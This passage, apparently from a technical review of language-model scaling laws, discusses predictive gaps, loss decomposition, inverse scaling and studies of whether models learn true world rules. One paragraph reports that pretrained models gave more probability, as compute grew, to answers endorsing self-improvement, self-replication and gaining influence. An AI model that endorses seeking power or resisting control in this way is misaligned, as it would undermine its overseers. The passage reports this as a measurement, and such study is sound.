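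The predicted exponent was 0.185 for a collection of simple stories (g = 0.325, c = 0.88) and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection had learning curves consistent with these values, without any adjustment to the theory. For the stories, 100 times as much text makes the useful context about 14 times as long and leaves 43% of the excess loss. The researchers used trained models to estimate g, so the test is not completely independent of language models, but several architectures gave similar values.

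In this theory, extra data mainly help a model use words further back. This gives some support to the idea that scaling replaces heuristics. If a model can use only the last few words before a verb, the nearest noun may be the best clue it has. With more data, it can use a subject further away. But it may do so with another heuristic that fails on still longer sentences. The theory predicts only how much the loss would fall.

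Theoretical work also weakens the link between how often units occur and the slope of the loss curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies artificial data generated by a grammar. In a classification task, the learning curve has a single S-shaped drop when all the grammar's rules are equally common, and becomes a power law when the rule frequencies follow one. But in next-token prediction, the paper finds that the exponent depends only on the grammar's hierarchical structure, whereas the simple models of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues would lead one to expect it to depend on the rule frequencies.

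The slope of a curve might therefore carry information that its smoothness doesn't. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts that shallow networks, kernel methods and models based on counts of short word sequences would learn more slowly from long contexts than deep networks do. A steep enough curve could then rule out some crude prediction methods. So far, the researchers have tested the theory only up to a useful context of a few tens of tokens, far short of the range of current models. They also suggest that quite different deep architectures may share the same exponent, in which case the slope would not identify which mechanism a model uses.

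## Which errors can persist while the average loss keeps falling?

The average loss can fall while the loss on some kinds of text stays level or rises, if those kinds make up a small enough share of the tokens.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide the tokens of a test set into groups, such as code, legal prose and verbs with a misleading noun in front of them. If w_i is group i's share of the tokens and L_i is its average loss, the total loss is

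L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

Each group can have its own scaling law:

L_i = E_i + k_i/C^γ_i

Here C is compute, and k_i and γ_i are constants for the group. E_i is the group's floor, which includes its entropy and its limiting gap. The floor of the total loss is the weighted average of the group floors. Groups with small exponents improve slowly, so they make up a growing share of the reducible loss as the others improve.

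Suppose a predictive proxy leaves a gap of 0.5 nats on 2% of tokens at every scale. Where only one continuation is possible, this gap means the model gives it a probability of 0.61. The proxy adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 nats to the average loss. The nearest-noun rule would add the same amount if it made its 1.76-nat error on one token in 176.

No fit to the total loss would show this, because the 0.01 nats is constant and becomes part of the fitted floor. Estimates of that floor differ by far more than 0.01 nats. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised Chinchilla's floor from 1.69 to 1.82, a change 13 times as large.

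The proxy could even get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose Chinchilla's predictive gap is 0.25 nats, of which this group contributes 0.01 and the other 98% of tokens contribute 0.24. Using 91 times the compute halves the 0.24 to 0.12. The table shows three possibilities for the small group.

| Gap within the small group | Total gap afterwards | Fall in the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Halves to 0.25 nats | 0.125 | 0.125 |
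| Stays at 0.5 nats | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Doubles to 1 nat | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The total loss falls by similar amounts in all three cases. The largest difference is 0.015 nats, while the 2022 formula's predictions for the larger runs of Videau and colleagues were off by about 0.1 nats. A constant gap would eventually stand out because everything else would shrink. But at this rate, the small group would account for half of the total gap only once training used about a billion times Chinchilla's compute.

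Groups of tokens with little weight in the average loss include the first few tokens of a context window, where otherwise similar models differ, and tokens that the model would learn only if training continued.

### Do groups improve at different rates?

To find out, researchers have to measure the groups separately. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 transformers, 85 on each of three corpora: openly licensed text, filtered web pages, and web pages mixed with synthetic rephrasings. For each of several compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 operations, they tried different splits between parameters and tokens and kept the best. They then compared how fast these models improved on different kinds of text.

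They assume that the loss on a group follows a pure power law, αF^(−β), where F is the compute. Dividing one group's law by that of a baseline group gives the relative scaling law:

G(F) = (α₁/α₀) × F^(β₀ − β₁)

The subscript 0 marks the baseline. On logarithmic axes, the ratio G is a straight line that slopes down if the group improves faster than the baseline and up if it improves more slowly. Held and colleagues fitted this line directly to the ratios. They interpreted a slope only if its sign was significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the data.

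The first case was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. With the openly licensed corpus and the smallest budget, the loss was 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions, and 16% higher on social science questions. At the largest budget, both losses were within 5% of the science and engineering loss. The humanities gap also narrowed with the filtered web pages, but only from 21% to 12%.

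The pattern was less uniform across varieties of English. Held and colleagues used written texts from the International Corpus of English, which samples about a million words of each country's English in the same way. The loss fell for every variety, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English gained 0.3% to 0.5% relative to US English, while Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3% to 0.8% and Sri Lankan English by 0.5% to 0.9%. Singapore English stayed about level with US English. For the models trained on filtered web pages, the lines for Canadian and Sri Lankan English crossed at 3 × 10^19 operations, so someone comparing varieties at a single small compute budget could misjudge which one most needs help.

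Across ten varieties, the slopes correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each region when the texts were collected. Varieties with ten times as many speakers had slopes 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points better. The natural explanation is that larger populations wrote more of the training data, but speaker numbers are only a rough measure of that share, and ten varieties are a small sample. The gaps shifted when Held and colleagues made the models larger but not when they trained a small model on more tokens, which suggests that extra capacity benefits the common varieties most.

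The third case used Anthropic's model-written test questions about AI risk. Held and colleagues measured how much probability their models gave to the risky answers. As compute grew, this probability rose for answers endorsing self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence. For answers endorsing scheming or resisting human control, it stayed flat or fell by up to 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. These models had only been pretrained, so their answers are predictions of text. Nobody knows how often human writing would continue such questions with the risky answer, so the rise could be a move towards the true distribution or away from it.

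### How to read a widening gap

The ratio between two losses can grow while the difference between them shrinks. If the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.80 bits per byte on one variety and from 1.10 to 0.89 on another, the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09, but the ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.11. Held and colleagues prefer ratios because a small difference in loss can greatly change what a big model can do, but the average loss depends on the differences.

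The missing floor is a bigger problem for measuring predictive gaps. Suppose a model has the same predictive gap on two groups at every scale, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 nats. When the gap is 1 nat, the losses are 2 and 2.5, a ratio of 1.25. Once the gap has halved, they are 1.5 and 2, a ratio of 1.33. Under the relative law, the second group would appear to fall behind, although the model is equally close to the true distribution on both. This effect could explain part of the result for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because there is no obvious reason why English should be more predictable in countries with more speakers online.

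If the ratio of two losses follows a pure power law, a closing gap will eventually reverse. With the mixed corpus, the humanities loss fell from 3.16 to 1.61 bits per byte over the range of budgets, while the science loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56. If both trends continued, the losses would meet at about 2 × 10^20 operations, and at 10^21 the humanities loss would be 8% lower than the science loss. The curves may instead flatten towards separate floors, but the experiments stop too early to tell. Chinchilla's training took nearly 6,000 times as much compute as the largest budget, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token.

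Still, the results suggest that scaling lowers the loss across all large parts of a corpus. The loss fell in every subject area and English variety, and with another set of models it also fell on nine other benchmarks. If scaling leaves some errors in place, they are more likely to be in narrow kinds of context than in a whole academic field or national variety.

### Splitting the loss by rank

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* divides the loss differently, by how highly the model ranks the correct token. For each token in the text, let e be the number of vocabulary tokens that the model gives a higher probability than the correct one. Tokens with the same e form a group. Let p_e be the group's share of all tokens in the text, and let Q_e be the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens in the group. The loss is then −Σ p_e ln Q_e, because the logarithm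 of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

The Q_e need not add up to one. If S is their sum and q_e = Q_e/S, then replacing Q_e with S × q_e and adding and subtracting Σ p_e ln p_e gives three parts:

loss = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e/q_e) − ln S

The first part is the error-entropy, which is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank. The second is self-alignment, the KL divergence between how often each rank is correct and the normalised probability the model gives that rank. The third is ln S, which the paper calls the confidence. It is subtracted, and it grows as the model gives correct tokens more probability.

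Suppose a model ranks the correct token first 60% of the time, second 30% and third 10%, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct token is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05 in those three cases. The error-entropy is 0.90 nats, and self-alignment and the confidence term add about 0.05 each, for a total loss of 1.00 nats.

The paper measured these parts for 32 public models with up to about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, web text and code. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each part against the logarithm of the number of parameters. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains, and these are its values for Wikipedia:

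| Models | Total loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Pythia | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| All 32 models | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

From such results, the paper concludes that only error-entropy scales and that the other parts don't change consistently with size. In the pooled fits, error-entropy follows a line slightly better than the total loss does on all three kinds of text (0.90 against 0.87 on web text and 0.72 against 0.67 on code).

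The evidence about the other two parts is weaker. The pooled models come from families with different training data and tokenizers, but the fit accounts only for model size. If a part depends on the data or the tokenizer, its values will scatter in the pool even if it changes regularly with size within each family. The separate fits suggest that this happens. Self-alignment has an R² of at least 0.85 for the Qwen models on all three kinds of text, and confidence has an R² of 0.70 to 0.84 for the Pythia models. But each family has only five to eight models, so a good fit could easily arise by chance. These fits therefore can't establish the claim that only the first part scales.

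None of the three parts of the loss is the predictive gap, so although self-alignment tended to rise with model size, this does not by itself show that an error grows while the total loss falls. In the earlier choice between "tea" and "coffee", a perfect model ranks "tea" first and has an error-entropy of 0.63 nats, which is its entire loss. A model that swaps the two probabilities ranks the less likely word first every time but has the same error-entropy, because entropy depends only on how frequent the ranks are, not on which rank has which frequency. Self-alignment is not the gap either, because even a perfect model usually has some self-alignment loss if contexts differ in how predictable they are.

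The example also shows that error-entropy can't keep falling as a pure power law, since it has a floor wherever writers have a real choice. The paper explains the slowdown in total loss differently. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90% of the loss in small models but less in larger ones, so the parts that don't scale make up a growing share. The entropy of the text would also slow the curve, and the fits have no constant that could separate the two explanations.

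### Rare sentences

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) studied which sentences models misjudge, using an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that output and compared the models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sentences from it.

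The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Any imperfect model underestimates text from the true source on average, so where the errors occur is more informative than the average underestimation. LeBrun and colleagues garbled test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens, with up to 30 edits per sentence. The models gave the garbled versions too much probability, in effect moving probability from rare but well-formed sentences to ill-formed ones.

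After about five passes through the training sentences, the medium-sized model matched their true probabilities almost perfectly, but its errors on new sentences remained. When the researchers trained models on 30 million sentences, in 60 batches of fresh text, the error on new sentences fell at first and then seemed to level off. They concluded that more data reduces the underestimation but doesn't eliminate it.

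A power law would look much the same at that point. With Chinchilla's data exponent of 0.28, the sixtieth batch would reduce the error by only 0.5%, which random fluctuations could easily hide. The medium-sized model had the same architecture as the source, so it could in principle have represented the true probabilities. If its error did level off above zero, the cause would therefore be in the training. The size of the errors may not carry over to current models of English, because these models had fewer than a billion parameters and, according to LeBrun and colleagues, their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one.

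### Text that the model writes itself

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how uncertain a model is about the next token when it continues its own text instead of text that people wrote. The results are given as perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 (3.17 nats per token) on human text, but the equivalent figure for its uncertainty in its own text was 61.2 (4.11 nats). The two would be equal for a model with the true probabilities. The uncertainty grew as the generated text got longer, and it also drifted in the older recurrent networks tested.

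Braverman and colleagues also proved that a small predictive gap doesn't rule this out. Their bound on the difference grows with text length, and they showed that it can't be improved in the worst case. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, the gap would have to be below about 0.000004 nats per token to guarantee a difference of less than 1 nat. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates this bound, so the worst case is still a concern.

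Larger models have only partly solved the problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the same difference in four families of models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the difference barely changed with size in the older families (Llama 2 and Pythia) and fell with an exponent of about −0.13 in the newer ones (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5). For programming solutions, the exponents were about −0.2 and −0.35, respectively. Their theory predicts an exponent of −0.10 for the stories, at which cutting the difference to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

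In their theory, rare tokens cause the drift. A model may generate a token that appeared only once in its training data, and that token then becomes part of an unfamiliar context for everything that follows. If the frequency of the kth most common token is proportional to k^−a, the chance of generating a token that appeared once falls as m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training examples. For ordinary text, a is about 1, so the exponent is close to zero. For code, a is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of about −0.33. The measurements roughly agree, but Cao and colleagues tested only three datasets and say that more are needed to establish the relationship.

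People who use chat assistants rarely see this drift because developers suppress unlikely tokens when generating text and train the models further to follow instructions. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, both reduce the models' uncertainty but raise their loss on human text. The output becomes more coherent because the model moves away from the human distribution.

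### Tasks that got worse with scale

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11, after testing them on models whose training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Most of the tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a typo, and larger models were more likely to correct it. In another, the model is told that π is redefined as 462 and has to answer a question that depends on the new value.

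A third, called hindsight neglect, tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, every example in the prompt is a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost, but in the final question the outcome and the expected value disagree. A model that judges bets by their outcomes therefore answers the final question incorrectly, even though its method works on every example.

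McKenzie and colleagues identified four likely causes: memorised text that overrides the prompt, imitation of unwanted patterns in the training data, an easier task that resembles the real one, and misleading examples. These causes imply different things about the predictive gap. Someone who has just redefined π normally uses the new value afterwards, so a model that ignores the definition is probably further from the true distribution in that context. But if people often make a certain mistake in logic, a model that gets better at predicting their text can give worse answers as a result.

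According to *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), performance on six of the eleven tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. With a single worked example in the prompt, the scaling trend became U-shaped or flat on all eleven. McKenzie and colleagues also found one task, about instructions hidden in the input, on which performance first improved with scale and then got worse. They concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones.

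Inverse scaling still occurs. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructs tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 115 benchmark problems, which made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%. Selecting problems on which larger models do worse also picks up some they got wrong by chance, so the true effect may be smaller. But the pattern appeared in four model families, and on most problems in the same benchmarks, larger models did not do worse.

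## When the true rule is known, do trained models end up using it?

When researchers generate training data with a program, they know the rule behind the data and its entropy, which nobody knows for ordinary text. They can then subtract the entropy from the loss to get the predictive gap, which measures how closely a model matches the true distribution on text like its training text.

The loss doesn't show whether the model uses the rule. To find out, researchers can compare the model's internal calculations with the rule, or test the model in situations that never occur in its training data.

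### From single tokens to pairs

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such chains, mostly with two or three different tokens. Each sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the models had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

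A crude method counts how often each token has appeared so far. The correct method counts only the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current one. Suppose the current token is B, and earlier Bs were followed by A seven times, B once and C twice. All sets of probabilities were equally likely at the outset, so the best estimate adds one to each count and gives A a probability of 8/13, or 0.62. The crude method ignores the current token. In a chain that switches between two tokens with probability 0.1, it gives each token a probability of about one half, so its loss is 0.69 nats, although the chain's entropy rate is only 0.33.

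Edelman and colleagues tracked the KL divergence between the models' predictions and the true probabilities. At first the models gave every token the same probability. The loss then dropped, and the predictions closely resembled those of the crude method. After a long plateau, the loss dropped again, almost to the level of the best possible method. Even that method's predictions differ slightly from the true probabilities, because it has to estimate the chain from a limited sample.

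The models' attention patterns, which show how much each position draws on earlier ones, confirmed that the mechanism had changed. In the trained two-layer models, the first layer fetched the token before each position, and the second layer used this to find the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. One-layer models never made the transition. When the next token depended on the two before it, larger models first gave all tokens equal probability, then predicted from counts of single tokens, then of pairs, and finally of triples.

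The heuristic may have delayed learning of the rule. When the researchers trained models on chains where single-token counts were useless, the models learned the correct method much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers an explanation for the long plateaus. If a model uses shorter token sequences than the rule requires, the loss is almost flat around its current parameters, so each training step changes them very little. Someone who saw only the plateau could mistake its loss for the entropy.

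This is the clearest case of a model replacing a heuristic with the true rule, but the conditions favoured that outcome. Two layers are enough to represent the rule, and on most chains the crude method raises the loss throughout the sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data and didn't test models on chains drawn differently from the training chains.

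### From memorised sums to rotations

With limited data, a model can memorise its examples instead of learning the rule. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that did this at first while learning addition modulo 113, where sums start again from zero at 113, much as hours do on a clock. The network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but failed on the rest until much later in training. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

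Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles, with 113 steps to a full turn. To add two angles x and y, it used identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the sums wrap around automatically. The loss on the training pairs was low both before and after the network generalised, but the loss on unseen pairs changed greatly. The general method had developed gradually inside the network before that change.

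The data came from an ordinary program that adds the numbers and takes the remainder, while the network uses a different method. But the two methods give the same answer for every pair, so a difference in mechanism doesn't always matter. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites an explanation of grokking by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. It also cites studies in which a general method appeared early in training and later faded.

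### A shortcut that fails at one decisive token

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that looks easy but on which ordinary next-token training fails. In each graph, several paths lead out from a central node and never meet. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the central node and the last node of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre. The node labels and the order of the list change from graph to graph, so the model can't memorise a single solution.

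A simple solution is to start at the goal and trace the links back to the centre. During training, however, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each node. Once the path has left the centre, the model can look up the previous node in the list and copy the node it leads to, without considering the goal. This works for every node except the first after the centre, where the model must choose among all the paths.

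Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers, one of them a pretrained GPT-2, and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture. The models reached perfect accuracy on as many as 200,000 training graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the correct path only about as often as they would have by picking the first step at random. When given a randomly chosen first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

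The task has zero entropy because the list and the goal determine the whole path. With five paths, a model that guesses evenly on the first step and gets every later step right has a loss of 1.61 nats on the first step and zero on the rest. If four nodes follow the centre, the average loss is 0.40 nats per node. If 100 nodes follow it, the average is only 0.016, but the model still ends up in the wrong place four times out of five.

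The loss on the first step does not teach the model to trace back from the goal. Once the lookup has fitted the later nodes, they provide no further training signal, so the model can learn the tracing only from whether its first step is right. That step is right only if the model performs every step of the tracing correctly. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that partial progress therefore does not reduce the loss, so training has to search through all the combinations of operations. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations.

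The same architectures could learn the task under different training. When the researchers reversed the paths, so that the model started at the goal and worked back to the centre, accuracy rose sharply. They also hid the correct earlier nodes during training, which makes the lookup useless. Most models then couldn't fit even the training graphs, but on some easier graphs, models solved the task and learned the last nodes of the path first. In at least those cases, the network could represent a solution that ordinary training didn't find.

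Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that more data wouldn't help, because the lookup fits any number of training graphs. They suspect that something similar happens with stories, where a model could learn how a resolution follows from a backstory without learning to plan the backstory in advance. They say this conjecture would be hard to test.

### A rule that appears and then fades

Zhang and Chen test models on questions that require combining two facts. To complete "The birthplace of Ada's mother is", a model has to recall that Ada's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Rome. Their artificial world has two groups of 500 entities, each with ten facts of its own. The training set contains all the single facts about both groups, but it includes sentences that combine two facts only for the first group. A model that has learned a general way of combining facts should also be able to answer such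 questions about the second group.

Zhang and Chen know how they generated the sentences, so they could calculate how much memorising them reduces the loss. After "Ada's mother's", a general predictor, which treats everyone alike, gives each of the ten relations recorded for Beth a probability of one tenth, a loss of 2.30 nats. But the training set contains, on average, only two combined sentences for each beginning of this kind, so memorising which relations occur there saves 1.37 of the 2.30 nats. With smaller savings at other positions, reproducing the training-set frequencies gives the lowest training loss, 2.03 nats per combined sentence below the general predictor's.

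Much of this saving wouldn't carry over to newly generated sentences, where the memorised frequencies would often be wrong. But 0.35 nats of it come from the real regularity that combined sentences never begin with anyone from the second group. A model has to learn this regularity to match the true distribution of this corpus, although it doesn't show how to combine facts.

Three existing designs, including a standard eight-layer transformer, never correctly answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second group. Zhang and Chen then built a family of models called Baton, which run the same layers twice and pass the intermediate answer, such as Beth, to the second run as if it were an input token. Two of the three versions correctly answered nearly all the questions when training scored only the final answers. When training scored every token, as it does for language models, the best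 version reached an average peak of 78% and then fell to 49%.

The reward for memorising frequencies didn't cause the decline. The researchers removed that reward by replacing the training targets at the uncertain positions with the general predictor's probabilities. Peak accuracy rose to 93%, but accuracy still fell to 58% by the end. It stayed at 99% or above only when they also limited scoring in the combined sentences to the answer. During the decline, the models could still recall both facts and usually identified the intermediate person, but they made errors when applying the second fact.

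Zhang and Chen don't know why predicting the other tokens has this effect. They used small models and a single sentence template, so the same may not happen in language models. Still, their results show that further training on the same data can damage a general method that a model has already learned.

### What the training data imply but never state

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether models infer unseen facts from a rule that holds throughout an artificial world. One of their worlds has 1,024 states and two actions, left and right, each of which undoes the other. If "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, then "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2. The researchers trained models on sequences made from 95% of the transitions and tested them on the other 5%, which all followed from the training transitions and the rule.

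Models that saw every intermediate state learned the training transitions but did no better than chance on other transitions. This happened with transformers and several other architectures, and with four kinds of rule. Averaged over architectures and worlds, 64% of the wrong answers were what the model would have given if two different actions had the same effect. The models successfully applied only the trivial rule that two actions are identical.

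When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, the models had to predict where a series of actions led. Accuracy on the held-out transitions then averaged 96% for three of the rules but stayed low for rules under which repeating an action several times leads back to the start. With sequences of two actions, a transformer got 95% of the transitions right when they followed directly from the training data, but only 49% when it first had to infer another unseen transition. Training on sequences of four actions raised the 49% to 95%.

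The source of the training sequences never produces the held-out transitions. A table of the transitions it does produce always gives the right next state, so the table's loss on fresh sequences from the same source would be as low as that of a model with the rule. In this setting, a model can match the true distribution completely and still lack the rule.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned pretrained language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about people with invented names. Some sentences named everyone, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others skipped the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". After training on sentences that named everyone, the models inferred only about 1% of the unseen facts. Training on the shorter phrasing raised the share to 45% for facts about predecessors and successors and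 73% for grandparents. Neither phrasing helped the models infer a child from a parent. One likely reason is that a parent can have several children. Adding such branches to an artificial world also lowered accuracy.

### Valid moves without a board

Even where a mistake does raise the loss, a model can have a tiny predictive gap and know almost nothing about the rule. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4. Players take turns dropping disks into seven columns and continue until the board is full, even after someone gets four in a row. A move is valid unless its column is full. If the columns hold 1,000 disks each, a model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one seventh offers only valid moves in more than 99% of possible board states.

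This model would also have a low loss, even though it doesn't distinguish an empty board from a nearly full one. If players choose at random among the open columns, no column fills up until about 96% of the moves have been played, and until then the model's probabilities are exactly right. Over a whole game, its predictive gap averages about 0.02 nats per move, a tenth of Chinchilla's gap per token on the 2022 coefficients.

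Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that is always right about which next moves are valid must also be right about which sequences of moves are valid. A model that is almost always right about the next move may still be wrong about longer sequences, because two board positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their valid moves differ. They therefore propose two tests with longer sequences. One checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same state. The other checks whether it recognises continuations possible from one state but not from another.

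They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set contained the shortest route between each origin and destination, another contained shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third contained random walks. In all three cases, the model's most likely next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time. The table shows the scores on the two longer tests, where 1 is perfect. It also shows the share of routes that were valid when each turn the model chose had some chance of being replaced by a random valid one.

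| Training routes | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart (recall) | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. For the model trained on random walks, the map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over the rest of the city. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan. The model's errors were therefore not just random mistakes in following a correct map.

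Random walks probably helped because they reach places that efficient routes avoid, where a rule of thumb for finding short routes would fail. The random-walk set also had about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-route set, but quantity alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The set with changed street lengths had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-route set, and the model trained on it hardly did better. In the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games also did much better on these tests than one trained on championship games.

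In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied training models to predict several future tokens at once. Their analysis suggests that this makes a model's internal representations of different routes to the same place more similar, but can also create invalid shortcuts. In a toy example, one path led from A through C to E and another from B through D to E. Two-step prediction strengthened a link from A to D, although no path in the training data contained that link. They report that adding training targets for the model's internal states reduced such errors on artificial graphs and taxi routes.

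### Accurate orbits without gravity

Physics offers a sharper test because one compact law explains many different observations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier positions, recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999), even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

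The researchers tested the model with a method called an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned it on many small new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, such as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the planets. Then they looked at how it extended each task to new cases. If the model has organised its knowledge by that state, it should give similar answers to two cases if and only if their states are similar.

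The orbit model did poorly on this test. After further fine-tuning, it also predicted the force on each planet poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that described its predicted forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

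If the model's predictions follow no simple law, a search for a simple formula may well produce a different one for each sample, so the five odd formulas don't mean that the model contained five laws of gravity. The task may also have been unfair in one respect. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions may not contain enough information to determine the force. The comparison model received the masses. The lack of masses wouldn't by itself explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

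The researchers found a clearer substitute for the rule in Othello. They took a model that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to output the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. To predict the next move, a model needs only enough information about the board to determine which moves are legal. Across several architectures, models tended to treat positions with the same legal moves alike.

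### Ellipses and forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied to the orbit study in *From Kepler to Newton*. They found that a few changes to the training led a transformer to represent forces internally. They began with how the original model represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. The map of space that the published model learned was still distorted.

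Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the models better at correcting their own errors. They then varied how many positions the models could see. To find out what the models calculated, they looked for physical quantities that a linear formula could recover from the internal activations.

With 100 positions, the readout was almost perfect for the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit (R² of about 0.998) and less accurate for the force (about 0.9). With two positions, the pattern reversed, and the R² for the force was about 0.999. The researchers call the long-context models Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses, and the short-context models Newtonian.

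Two positions are enough because the next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step. A model given only these two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. A model given many positions can fit an ellipse to them and extend it. The Keplerian models predicted more accurately because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing by prediction error would therefore have picked the model that relies less on forces.

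Both mechanisms are correct for these data, because a planet orbiting a single fixed sun follows an ellipse. If a second star passed by, Newton's method could include its pull, but the old ellipse would no longer describe the planet's path. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models will generalise better to such unfamiliar cases.

The reply shows that the negative result depended on training choices, but it doesn't repeat the original test. All the planets in its simulations orbit the same kind of sun, and the force depends only on position, so the model never has to infer a mass. The evidence for forces comes from linear readouts, which show that the information is present but not that the model uses it to predict. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. For most web text, nobody knows which restriction would favour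 the true rule.

### Arithmetic in real language models

Arithmetic is one of the few parts of a web corpus with a rule anyone can write down. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that a language model's internal calculations on mathematical tasks were more like "bags of heuristics" than a coherent general method. Another group described a model trained on Othello in the same way.

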